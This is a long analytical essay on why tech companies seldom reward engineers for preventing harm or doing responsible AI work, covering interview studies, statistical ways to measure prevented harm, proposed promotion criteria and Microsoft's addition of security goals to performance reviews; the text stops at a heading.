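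James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to find proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing its product down. He didn't think he saw any during his internship. An engineer who wants to launch a feature can point to an experiment in which viewing time rose, but to meet the standard James faced, an engineer who wants to prevent harm would have to estimate how much money the company would lose from harm that hasn't happened yet.

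Engineers responded to targets when they had them. When one interviewee recommended software for comparing a model's results across groups of people, engineers asked him what threshold they should reach, such as 80 or 85 percent. There was often no clear answer, because neither the law nor the company had defined what counted as fair.

Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. James had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues were mainly concerned with the loss of knowledge and working relationships, but a reorganisation could also hurt an engineer's rating. A manager who arrives in November has to defend work she never saw when ratings are calibrated, and she can easily leave out preventive work that didn't lead to a launch.

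Staff who raised concerns carried much of the risk themselves. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the person who discovered a problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

Ali and colleagues infer that companies probably judge people by their contribution to the main metrics, so an engineer who holds up a product to examine an ethical concern puts her own promotion at risk. This is plausible, given how companies such as Meta write their reviews, but none of the interviewees they quote describes a promotion decision.

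### The low status of data work

Engineers also care about what their colleagues admire, and many admire work on models more than work on data. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health. They found that 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", their term for a fault in data that causes failures later on. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) says that companies undervalue data work and their models fail downstream as a result.

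The engineer on the speech-recognition team who collected recordings from one region and corrected the transcripts was doing data work. If he had instead trained a larger model on the faulty transcripts, he would have had a more impressive project to describe in his review, and the errors might not have been found until after his promotion.

Low status can also shift blame onto data workers. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced data labelling in India, describes how people who regard models as neutral attribute bias to the labellers. An engineer who holds this view has little reason to check the labelling instructions, even though he may have written them.

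In a panel discussion published as *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), the statistician Bhramar Mukherjee said that reluctance to do data work is a persistent complaint in data science. The panel wanted incentives to reward good data as much as new methods.

Responsible AI work in general seems to have a similar image. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people, ten of them scientists or engineers, at 13 companies between July and September 2023. Seven interviewees said people saw responsible AI as grunt work. One said some engineers cared more about technically interesting problems than about what customers had asked for. If engineers do hold these views, a company that changed its promotion rules would still have to persuade them that the work is worth doing.

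### When a statement pays better than the work

An engineer's manager has little reason to reward harm prevention unless the company gains something from it. When Wang and colleagues asked what had made companies take responsible AI more seriously, all 16 interviewees mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned the law. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to use when arguing with their own leaders. Good publicity had little effect, except at one company, which tried to live up to an ethics award.

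These pressures reward a company for looking responsible. An interviewee from a very large entertainment company said that firms were competing to show how responsibly they built advanced AI, but nobody agreed on how much was enough, so a firm didn't have to do much. Publishing a set of principles takes a few weeks of staff time, while a thorough fairness test might take months and delay a launch, and customers may be unable to tell which a company has done. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies often have more incentive to make empty statements than to do the work.

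Genuine responsible AI work can even count against a company. One interviewee's employer did such work but kept quiet about it because it feared that journalists would criticise the attempt. Another interviewee said that companies worried about lawsuits, even weak ones, because opposing lawyers could uncover embarrassing material. An engineer who documents a serious fault may therefore create a record that the company's lawyers would rather not have.

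Empty statements have some use. Two interviewees said that a public show of ethics could lead to real action later, and others quoted the company's stated values when they asked for resources. Staff at one company rewarded product teams that dealt with responsible AI concerns by reducing their compliance paperwork, a modest incentive that required no change to pay.

A responsible AI specialist's career depends on companies staying interested in the work. Interviewees said that budgets for responsible AI grew in good years and shrank in bad ones. One said that an engineer who dislikes her manager can usually move to another team, but a responsible AI specialist may have to leave the company, because there is often only one such team.

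### Whom an engineer has to convince

For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 others. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Even engineers with a fairly strong position at work often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and company incentives and insecure personal circumstances held them back.

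The engineers in that study saw product managers as the people they had to convince, but product managers see their own power differently, according to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026). Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. The managers said that they upheld standards set by others and that decisions about ethics belonged to their superiors or to specialist teams. One assumed that colleagues had already checked the AI tool he was using.

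Jae, a product manager in this study, made the plainest statement about promotion: "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae wanted to be promoted but couldn't ship the product. Jae was also frightened by the number of AI products that companies were shipping without audits, and thought it would be a disaster to stop people from shipping and not tell them how to proceed. Another interviewee, Jack, said that employees look at their targets, which are all about growth and speed, so managers have to tell them that the company will measure them on responsibility too.

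In the survey, 37 percent named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly. This ranked fourth, behind uncertainty about what responsibility meant (77 percent), a lack of resources or tools (46 percent), and training. Oddly, 27 percent ticked "none", so at least 4 percent must have ticked both "none" and a lack of clarity.

People tended to take the precautions that required less work. About 47 percent had acted to protect private data, 30 percent had tested for bias, 25 percent had audited an AI tool, and 14 percent had done adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Audits and bias tests had a statistically significant link with clear incentives, but protecting data and documenting models did not. That fits the multitask model, since audits and bias tests take time that could be spent on shipping.

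Smith and colleagues also report that company policies, principles and committed leaders were associated with greater use of every precaution. They say these made some practices up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the effect because the figure is an odds ratio. If 3 percent of people at companies without an AI policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply 31 percent at companies with one, about ten times as many. For responsible AI training, a much more common practice, the odds ratio for companies with principles was 7.1. If 25 percent of staff took the training at companies without principles, that ratio would imply 70 percent at companies with them, less than three times as many.

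These links don't prove that a policy or incentive causes the precautions. Each respondent described both the company and their own behaviour, and a conscientious company may have good policies and careful staff for the same reason. Only half of the respondents were product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. The survey also included people who only used a chatbot at work, so it is weaker evidence about engineers who build AI than a reader would expect from its title.

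### What had changed by 2025

Most of the accounts above describe companies between 2019 and 2024 and may no longer apply. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023, many developers had never thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their jobs, and those who tested for fairness usually did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. They also found that in later studies, many practitioners knew their company's policies, and some worked with established procedures for fairness testing. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

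Companies had also created more specialist jobs, such as responsible AI engineer, designer and policy analyst. These jobs let some engineers earn a salary for harm-reducing work, which only some of the people Rakova and colleagues met in 2019 could do. But in studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still reported that this work had far fewer staff than core AI development, and some still had time to test for bias only superficially.

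The change most relevant to promotion concerns documentation, such as records of how a team tested a model and where it failed. In earlier studies, people wrote these records mainly out of personal conviction and were seldom rewarded. Deng and colleagues report that good documentation has since become a key performance indicator for some practitioners, which motivates them to keep it up despite the work involved.

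They cite two studies for this, one about involving outside experts in correcting biased data and the other about how practitioners learn responsible AI at work. Neither was designed to examine pay or promotion, so it is unclear how many companies use such indicators or how much the indicators count in a review.

Documentation is also the easiest part of the work to count. A manager can see that an engineer has filed twelve model reports without knowing whether they made anyone safer. Practitioners in other studies feared that documentation would become a box-ticking exercise, the risk Goodhart's law describes. An indicator for reports would help Ana more if it also covered what her team did about the faults she recorded.

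Outside pressure can apparently raise the priority of a kind of work before a company rewrites its job ladder. Privacy came first in each of four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, which Deng and colleagues link to existing privacy laws. Practitioners in several studies also won support by citing laws that had not yet taken effect. Deng and colleagues give no promotion figures, so their findings don't show whether engineers who do privacy work are now promoted as fast as others.

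### Weaknesses shared by the interviews

The researchers mostly spoke to people who already cared about responsible AI. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees through earlier interviewees, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The results could be biased either way, because people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, while those with the worst experiences may have been too afraid.

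Some of the samples also include few ordinary machine learning engineers. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, of whom only four worked in engineering and another three in machine learning research. A researcher looking for responsible AI staff is unlikely to meet an engineer who was promoted after dropping a safety problem to finish a launch, though that engineer's account would be the most useful.

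None of these studies compares responsible AI work with other work that doesn't lead to a launch. Engineers who maintain old software, write tests or respond to outages at night may also feel that promotion committees ignore them. If so, a special reward for harm prevention would not fix the wider problem, and a company might do better to give more credit for all kinds of maintenance.

The samples are mostly Western. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the United States, 130 of the 161 papers in one place and 38 percent of studies in another, but the US and Britain are the two best-represented countries either way. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of machine learning, not generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because there is so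 little of it.

Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they are partly based on one another. Wang and colleagues write that responsible AI is often volunteer work that does not help people's careers, but they cite two earlier papers for the point about careers, including one by Ali and colleagues. The review's nine authors have all published studies of the kind they reviewed. Some researchers also have ties to the industry. Google funded the study of product managers, and two of the Wang study's three authors worked for a company in the responsible AI business.

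The interviews remain good evidence of what practitioners believe, and those beliefs affect behaviour. An engineer who thinks prevention will delay her promotion will avoid it even if she is wrong. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how promotion committees decide, because interviewees can report that a colleague was not promoted but rarely know what the committee said or how the successful candidates compared.

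### What promotion records would show

Large companies already hold the data that could settle much of this. They know each engineer's level, ratings, projects and promotion dates, and they keep the documents that managers wrote in support. An analyst could compare engineers who spent at least a fifth of the year on harm-reducing work with others of the same level, experience and department. Different results would call for different remedies:

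| Pattern in the records | Likely explanation | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ratings for harm-reducing work | Reviewers give it less credit | The review form, or who attends calibration |
| Equal ratings but fewer promotions | The job ladder omits the work, or there are too few senior posts | The ladder, or the number of posts |
| Equal promotions, but engineers drop the work in the year before they apply | Engineers expect it to count against them | Publish examples of promotions based on it |
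| No difference | The main problem is time and staff | Budgets and schedules |

The comparison needs many engineers. If 20 percent of engineers are normally promoted in a given year, but only 14 percent of those who do a lot of prevention work, a company would need about 600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. A large company could reach that number by combining several years of data, but a start-up could not.

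The analyst would also have to include people who left. Suppose each group has 100 engineers, with 20 promoted in the ordinary group and 14 in the prevention group. If 8 unpromoted engineers leave the ordinary group and 20 leave the prevention group, the promotion rates among those who remain are about 22 and 17.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 4 because the data no longer include the unpromoted engineers who left, most of whom were in the prevention group.

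A gap in promotion rates could have causes other than the work itself. Engineers who volunteer for prevention may care less about promotion, or managers may assign it to people they rate less highly. Cases where engineers didn't choose the work would be more informative, for example when a reorganisation moved a whole team onto safety testing. Comparing that team's promotions before and after the move with those of a similar team that didn't move would come closer to measuring the effect.

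Responsible AI work is also hard to track when it goes by another name. One person whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. An engineer who follows her example may get credit for the work under "engineering excellence". A search of the records for responsible AI would miss that work, so somebody would have to read the promotion documents to find it.

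GitLab's promotion files are open to other staff, so an employee could start by counting how many of the results in them involve preventing or repairing harm. The count would leave out engineers whom no manager nominated.

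## Measuring prevented harm and crediting it in promotion decisions

GitLab requires promotion documents to name a business result for each achievement, but preventing harm seldom produces one. For example, if an engineer's change stops a humiliating clip of a child from spreading, the engineer has no event to write about because the child has an ordinary week at school.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. Most of the companies rewarded people who solved problems at the last minute over people who prevented them. The last-minute problem solvers rose to senior posts, where they were likely to favour others like themselves.

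Prevention also takes time to show results. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as the output of a machine, and several years for complex ones, such as product development. A manager who cuts prevention sees output rise at first, because people have more time for visible work and the damage has not yet appeared. The review calendar makes this worse. According to Beck, engineers can take risks early in a review period, but towards the end those with nothing to show need any result that will look good.

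Credit is also hard to divide. A moderator may have spotted the clips, labellers sorted the examples, Ana trained the detector, and her manager let her spend two months on it. If the project would have failed without any one of them, each could claim credit for the whole result.

### What a clean record proves

An engineer could point to a clean record instead, such as 20 launches without a serious incident. This proves less than it seems to. If every launch has the same chance p of causing an incident, the chance of 20 clean launches in a row is (1 − p)^20. The upper limit on p, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

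**(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139**

If an engineer has made 20 launches without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, or one in every seven launches, at 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of incident-free launches. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 incident-free launches, or about thirty years for an engineer who launches ten things a year.

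Luck can also hide large differences between engineers. Suppose a careful engineer causes an incident in 1 percent of launches and a careless one in 4 percent. After 20 launches, 44 percent of careless engineers would have a clean record, while 18 percent of careful ones would have had at least one incident. A company would need about 420 launches from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A department of 50 engineers can reach that number in a year, so incident rates can help a company judge a department's methods. They are almost useless for judging one person.

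### Prevalence

Harm that occurs thousands of times a day is much easier to measure. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of all views that contain a given harm. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that reviewers check a sample of views from Facebook and Instagram for violations, and that the company publishes the result as a range, such as 0.18 to 0.20 percent, to reflect uncertainty. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta can often give only an upper limit because the sample contains too few cases for a precise estimate.

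Measuring even common harms requires large samples. To detect a fall in the share of views containing violations from 0.10 to 0.07 percent with 80 percent probability, a company would have to label about 150,000 randomly chosen views before the change and as many after it. At 30 seconds a view, the labeling would take 2,500 hours. Meta reduces the uncertainty by sampling more heavily where violations are more likely.

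According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after the company began using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributed to world events. A manager who judged engineers by these two figures would reward the nudity team and punish the violence team, even if the violence team had done better work.

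Company decisions can also change prevalence. Meta took steps in 2025 to allow more speech, which Social Media Today says led to greater exposure to harmful content. Changes in measurement can shift the figure too. According to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta attributed one shift largely to better training and new procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the company is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. If the AI labels clips differently from the human reviewers before it, an engineer's results could suddenly improve or worsen.

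An engineer can also lower prevalence by removing too much content. Meta therefore began publishing global figures for "enforcement precision" in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook, meaning that about 9 percent of enforcement decisions were mistaken. A promotion file that cites a fall in prevalence should also report precision.

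Prevalence also counts every view as equally harmful, so a clip that reaches 50 strangers abroad adds more to the total than one that reaches 30 of a child's classmates.

### Holdouts

A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on the old version to measure the effect of a change. Outside events affect both the holdout and the users who get the change, so comparing the two groups gives better evidence than comparing results before and after the change. If violent news doubles the number of disturbing clips, an engineer can still show that users with the new ranking see fewer of them than the holdout does.

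A holdout leaves some people without the protection. On an app with a billion daily views, a holdout of 1 percent of users accounts for about 10 million views a day. If a change cuts harmful views from 0.10 to 0.07 percent, the people in the holdout together see 3,000 more harmful clips a day than they otherwise would, or 84,000 over four weeks. A company might accept a holdout for rude comments but not for threats of violence.

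Holdouts can also understate the benefit. If bullies lose interest and stop posting because they have fewer viewers, people in the holdout see fewer of their clips too, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

### Asking users about bad experiences

Prevalence covers only content that breaks the company's rules. Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019, wanted the company to ask users what had harmed them. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023) describes a November 2020 proposal to set formal goals for reducing "bad experiences", as defined by users. Instagram did not adopt all of it, but gave the team more resources and ran a large survey in the summer of 2021.

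The survey covered 22 problems, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to crashes and too many advertisements. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, almost 240,000 people took part. In slides that later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) reported that 51.6 percent had experienced at least one problem in the past week. Each person was asked about only five of the 22 problems, so the share who had experienced at least one must be higher. Because the list includes mere annoyances, this share does not measure serious harm.

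The survey found harm that Meta's prevalence figures had missed. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6 percent said it had happened in direct messages, which Meta leaves out of those figures. In an October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, Béjar described a comment telling his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen", which upset her deeply but was far from breaking a rule.

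Instagram also gave the survey to a holdout, a group of users who had not received its recent well-being changes, and compared their answers with those of people using the normal app. It chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worries about privacy, a side effect that a team measuring only violent content would have missed. Because the holdout covered several teams' work at once, Instagram couldn't use it to tell which engineer deserved the credit.

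A survey that asks users whether they saw harmful content can miss a real improvement if a small group sees most of that content. Suppose each user watches 700 videos a week and harmful clips fall from 0.10 to 0.07 percent of views. If the clips are spread evenly, the share of users who see at least one in a week falls from about 50 to 39 percent, which a survey would easily detect. If the same 2 percent of users see all the clips, their average falls from 35 a week to about 25, but the share who see at least one stays at 2 percent. Asking how often users saw such clips might not help either, because the top answer in Instagram's survey was "10+", which covers both 35 and 25.

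Survey percentages are also easy to misread. Béjar wrote in his email that 21.8 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had been targets of bullying in the past week. He explained in later notes that this percentage covered only those who had reported some bad experience. Since 54.1 percent of the age group had reported one, about 12 percent of the whole group would have been targets. An engineer's file could contain the same mistake, and a committee with no data specialist might not notice.

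A company with good data on harm may still not set goals based on it. In an interview for Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, Béjar recalled that goals based on the harm users experienced would disappear when senior executives reviewed them. In August 2026, as a witness for US states that had sued Meta, he testified that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver safety features, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). However, documents that Béjar released show that Meta's internal guide to an older user survey had a section for teams that wanted to set goals based on its results, so some teams may have been able to do so.

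Researchers outside a company can run surveys that its executives can't cancel. psychoftech's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports on one such survey panel. But outsiders usually can't set up a holdout, so they can follow a trend but can't tell what caused it.

### Incidents, near misses and faults

Most companies already count incidents, but the count depends on whether people report them. In his email to Zuckerberg, Béjar estimated that only 1 percent of Instagram users who had a bad experience reported it. An easier report button that raised that share to 2 percent would double the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

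A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when somebody stops a faulty model an hour before launch. Near misses are more common than incidents, so they provide more data. A high count can mean a team is careless or that it reports honestly. If a company rewards low counts, people will stop reporting, as happens with workplace injuries. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects they knew about, hoping somebody else's would come out first. A company can reward people for reporting near misses and investigating them well, but it shouldn't use the total to rate a team.

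The number of faults found in testing has a similar weakness as a measure, since a bad product contains more of them. Two people testing independently can roughly estimate how many faults both missed. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both testers will tend to miss the faults that are hardest to find.

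Time to repair is simple to record. If a fault gives harmful clips 300,000 extra views a day, repairing it ten days earlier prevents 3 million of those views. But the clock usually starts when someone reports the fault, so a team that never looks for faults can have an excellent repair time. A company that rewards only fast repairs will also promote the rescuers whom Repenning and Sterman describe. It would do better to measure repair time from the day the fault first reached users, where the records allow it.

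### Ana's case before two committees

Suppose Ana applies for promotion to senior engineer with her work on the clips as one of her three results. The video app has a billion views a day. Her change cut humiliating clips from 0.10 to 0.07 percent of views, or from 1,000,000 to 700,000 views a day, and it reduced engagement by 0.2 percent. If the company measures engagement in views, it loses 2 million views a day, or nearly seven for each harmful view avoided.

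The table shows how a committee might judge this work under a ladder that rewards launches and under a revised one.

| | Launch-based ladder | Revised ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Engagement fell by 0.2% | 300,000 fewer harmful views a day |
| Cost | Two months without a launch | 0.2% of engagement and two months' work |
| Evidence | The usual launch experiment | A holdout, labelled samples and a check for harmless videos that the change demoted |
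| Sign of senior ability | A large or difficult launch | Finding an unassigned problem and solving it with other teams |
| Likely decision | Refuse, unless her other results are enough | Count it as a major result if the evidence is sound |

The committee using the launch-based ladder might sympathise with Ana and still refuse to promote her. Her ranking model raised viewing time, and without the work on the clips she would have had two more months to improve it. Under this ladder, her best strategy would have been to mention the clips to somebody else and keep working on the model.

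The revised ladder doesn't guarantee her promotion. The committee might find that a simpler filter would have achieved the same result at half the cost, or that a colleague designed the detector. It should also check whether her ranking model contributed to the problem, because otherwise engineers could earn credit for both a careless launch and its repair. If the clips made up 0.08 percent of views before she launched the model, 0.10 percent afterwards and 0.07 percent after the repair, her net contribution is 100,000 fewer harmful views a day, not 300,000.

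A promotion committee also shouldn't be the one to decide whether preventing one harmful view is worth losing seven ordinary ones. Senior leaders should settle that in advance, for instance by allowing each ranking team to give up to 0.5 percent of engagement a year to reduce harm. Ana's 0.2 percent loss would then be within the agreed limit, so nobody could hold it against her.

### Glue work and the written ladder

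Engineers use the term "glue work" for necessary work that doesn't lead to promotion. Reilly (2020) used the term in a conference talk, *Optimizing the 'glue work' in your team*, and gave examples such as talking to users, training new colleagues and noticing tasks that others have dropped. Some glue work is harm-reducing or human-centred.

Reilly, then a principal engineer at the website company Squarespace, told the story of a mid-level engineer who joins a team at a company with frequent outages, often caused by poor testing. She persuades senior colleagues to adopt common standards, and the team has to undo fewer of its changes. She also helps customers and gets two teams to stop working against each other. After two years of excellent reviews, she applies for promotion. The company promotes the people who wrote the code and designed the system, but tells her that she hasn't made a technical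 contribution and might consider project management.

Reilly says the story combines many true ones, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Reilly concedes that the engineer hadn't become any better at coding, and that audiences disagree about whether she deserved the promotion. Unpromotable work probably isn't shared evenly. Research that Reilly cites found that women volunteered for it 48 percent more often than men, and that managers asked women to do it 44 percent more often.

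Reilly tells engineers in this position to talk frankly with their manager, seek a title such as technical lead, and keep documents that show what they made happen. If that fails, they should temporarily do exactly what the job ladder lists and let other work drop. This is sensible career advice, but if Ana followed it, she would leave the clips alone until after her promotion. In *Glue work considered harmful*, Goedecke likewise calls engineers who gravitate towards glue work naive, because companies pass them over for people with more visible results.

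A sympathetic manager can't easily make an exception to the career ladder. Rebecca Murphey, who writes about engineering careers, points out that colleagues may see any departure from it as favouritism or bias. A manager may have used an engineer's glue work to win them good ratings, but a promotion depends on whether the engineer meets the written standard for the next level. Murphey adds that companies value other skills, but under other job titles and at other rates of pay. A company that wants to promote engineers for preventing harm therefore has to change the ladder.

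### How to rewrite the criteria

A promotion ladder could count a well-founded decision not to launch as a finished project. Suppose a feature would earn $2 million and a serious failure would cost $50 million. Stopping the launch makes financial sense if the chance of failure is above 4 percent. Twenty similar launches without a serious failure aren't enough to rule out a 4 percent risk; at 95 percent confidence, that would take 74. The engineer should write down the evidence, the expected gain and what would change her mind before anyone knows the outcome, and the promotion committee should judge that reasoning.

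A decision to stop a feature must also last, because the engineer has little to show for it if another team launches the feature a month later. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran said the most important aspect of a veto over an AI system was that nobody could overrule it in favour of other considerations.

The committee needs someone who can assess the work. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that companies neglect qualitative work partly because engineering teams often lack the skills for it. For Ana's file, the company could ask a child-safety specialist and a statistician from outside her department for written opinions. Neither should have a bonus that depends on the app's viewing time. Specialists may overrate their own field, so they should advise on the quality of the work, and the full committee should compare Ana with other candidates.

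To account for harm that appears late, a company could rate important projects again after one or two years. The second rating should affect pay rather than rank because, as Murphey notes, often the only way to reverse a promotion is a performance improvement plan, a formal warning that can end in dismissal. The company could hold back part of an equity award until the second rating and allow that rating to go up as well as down. Reviewers should also assess engineers who have since changed teams, and judge them by what they could have known at the time.

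Where incidents are too rare to measure, the committee has to judge how well the engineer worked. It could ask whether she tested the likely ways the product could fail, whether an independent colleague checked the tests, and whether she fixed the problems they found. The company can also plant faults and count how many her tests catch. If they catch 18 of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 90 percent of similar faults, though the true rate could be as low as 68 percent or as high as 99 percent. This is weak evidence about one person, but it is far more informative than waiting years to see whether an incident occurs.

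Here is how a revised ladder might describe this work at three levels:

- A mid-level engineer tests her own changes for harm and reports what she finds, including faults she caused.
- A senior engineer finds and reduces a significant harm that nobody assigned to her, measures the result where she can, and explains the cost.
- A staff engineer changes a shared tool or process so that several teams prevent a kind of harm without her help.

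A company could require harm-reducing work of every candidate for promotion or accept it in place of a product launch. Requiring it reaches more engineers but encourages token efforts, while accepting it as an alternative suits those who want to specialise but lets everyone else go on ignoring harm. A reasonable compromise would be to require basic harm testing at mid-level and accept larger harm-reducing projects in place of a launch from senior level upwards.

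### Objections to a revised ladder

Engineers may treat the new criteria as paperwork. Repenning and Sterman describe a company that introduced a new development process with formal reviews and compulsory project software. Engineers told the researchers that the process came on top of their normal work and that they worked around it to meet their deadlines. Their managers blamed a lack of discipline. Another company hired "compliance managers" to enforce a similar process. This suggests that a promotion ladder that requires prevention without giving people time for it will produce paperwork, which is also a risk when documentation is used as a performance indicator. A committee can reduce the risk by examining one piece of work closely instead of counting reports, but it can't make up for a schedule that leaves no time for prevention.

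Credit for stopping launches also gives engineers a reason to exaggerate danger. If a launch never happens, nobody learns whether the warning was right. But some launches will go ahead despite a warning, and the company can record how they turn out. If an engineer put the risk at 30 percent for each of ten such launches, and those estimates were accurate, the chance of nothing going wrong in any of them would be about 3 percent. For milder harms, the company could release the product to a small group of users and watch closely. In other cases, an estimate from someone with no stake in the decision would help.

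Judging prevention also depends on opinion, which can favour people who write well or whom the committee already likes. This serious problem also affects reviews of launches. Beck's advice to read a mediocre rating as a verdict on the manager's storytelling was about ordinary engineering reviews. Committees could borrow a method from Meta, which may have two people label a sample independently and ask a third to settle any disagreement. If two reviewers working independently often reach opposite conclusions about prevention files, the criteria are too vague and the company should rewrite them.

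When a company has a fixed number of promotions, promoting someone for preventing harm may mean that an engineer with a good launch has to wait. Beck calls this the Pie Problem, since people can get more either by making the pie bigger or by taking a larger slice from their colleagues. Engineers who lose out will resent the new ladder, and some may leave. Leaders who introduce it should either say openly that they are prepared to accept this or create extra senior posts.

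### A staggered trial

A company could test a revised ladder by introducing it in different departments at different times. A company with 18 engineering departments, for example, could draw lots to decide the order.

| Departments | First half-year | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six drawn first | Old ladder | Revised | Revised | Revised |
| Six drawn next | Old ladder | Old ladder | Revised | Revised |
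| Six drawn last | Old ladder | Old ladder | Old ladder | Revised |

In the second and third half-years, analysts can compare departments on the revised ladder with those still on the old one. Outside events such as layoffs or a public scandal would affect both groups, as they would with a holdout. Every department eventually gets the revised ladder, so managers may accept the delay more easily.

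The main outcome should be the share of working time that engineers spend on harm-reducing work. The revised ladder gives them a reason to relabel ordinary tasks as prevention, so the measure shouldn't rely on their own descriptions. Outside reviewers could read a random sample of projects from all departments and classify each one without knowing which ladder applied. The company should also track the number of launches and resignations, and measure harm through prevalence or a user survey. Analysts should count engineers under the department they belonged to at the start, because those who like prevention may move to departments that reward it.

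It would take longer to get an answer from promotion rates. Comparing them would require 600 engineers who do a lot of prevention work in each group. If one engineer in ten does that much, each group would need 6,000 engineers, and more if departments differ a great deal. Few companies are that large, and in the fourth half-year no departments are left on the old ladder for comparison.

A smaller experiment could show within weeks whether committees apply the new criteria. The company would give about 200 experienced committee members the same fictional file, resembling Ana's. Half would judge it under the old ladder and half under the new one. A sample of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 40 to 60 percent. If approval barely changed, the company would know that the new wording was not enough, and could revise it or retrain the committees before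 asking engineers to risk their careers on it.

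## Adding security or AI use to every employee's performance review

Microsoft added security to every employee's performance review without running such a trial. It announced the change in August 2024, and by December everyone had a security goal. Like other harm-reducing work, security work can delay a launch and produces no visible event when it succeeds, so Microsoft's experience gives some idea of what would happen if a large company put harm reduction into every review.

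The change followed two break-ins. In May and June 2023, the Chinese hacking group Storm-0558 is believed to have entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state-backed group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its executives' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined the Chinese attack, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in April 2024. According to GeekWire, the panel wanted the chief executive and the board of directors to oversee security directly and all senior leaders to be accountable for the necessary changes.

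Microsoft launched its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024. Microsoft's *Security above all else* set goals under six headings, many with a target of 100 percent, such as phishing-resistant sign-in for every user account. The company said it would use objectives and key results to track how well teams followed its new security standards, and would base part of its senior leaders' pay on security milestones.

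That month, chief executive Satya Nadella also told employees to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying features or support for older systems. An engineer can cite an instruction like this when a product manager asks why a launch is late. Jae, the product manager who wanted a promotion but couldn't ship, had no such instruction to cite.

### What employees had to record

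Microsoft's chief people officer, Kathleen Hogan, announced in a memo on 5 August 2024 that security would become a core priority in employees' reviews. Employees and managers hold these review conversations, called Connects, usually two or three times a year. Core priorities are goals that apply across the company, and Microsoft already had two, one on diversity and inclusion and one on what it expects of managers.

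Employees had to set their security priority at their first Connect of the fiscal year, which began on 1 July, and discuss their progress and impact at later ones. One part of the entry contained elements common to all employees. In the other part, which was optional, employees could write how they would apply the priority in their own role or team. The optional part was more relevant to engineering. For example, an engineer training a ranking model could use it to promise to delete personal data that the model doesn't need.

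Microsoft said that by December 2024, about eight months after the government panel's report, every employee had a defined security priority and had discussed their impact with their manager.

### What Microsoft left open

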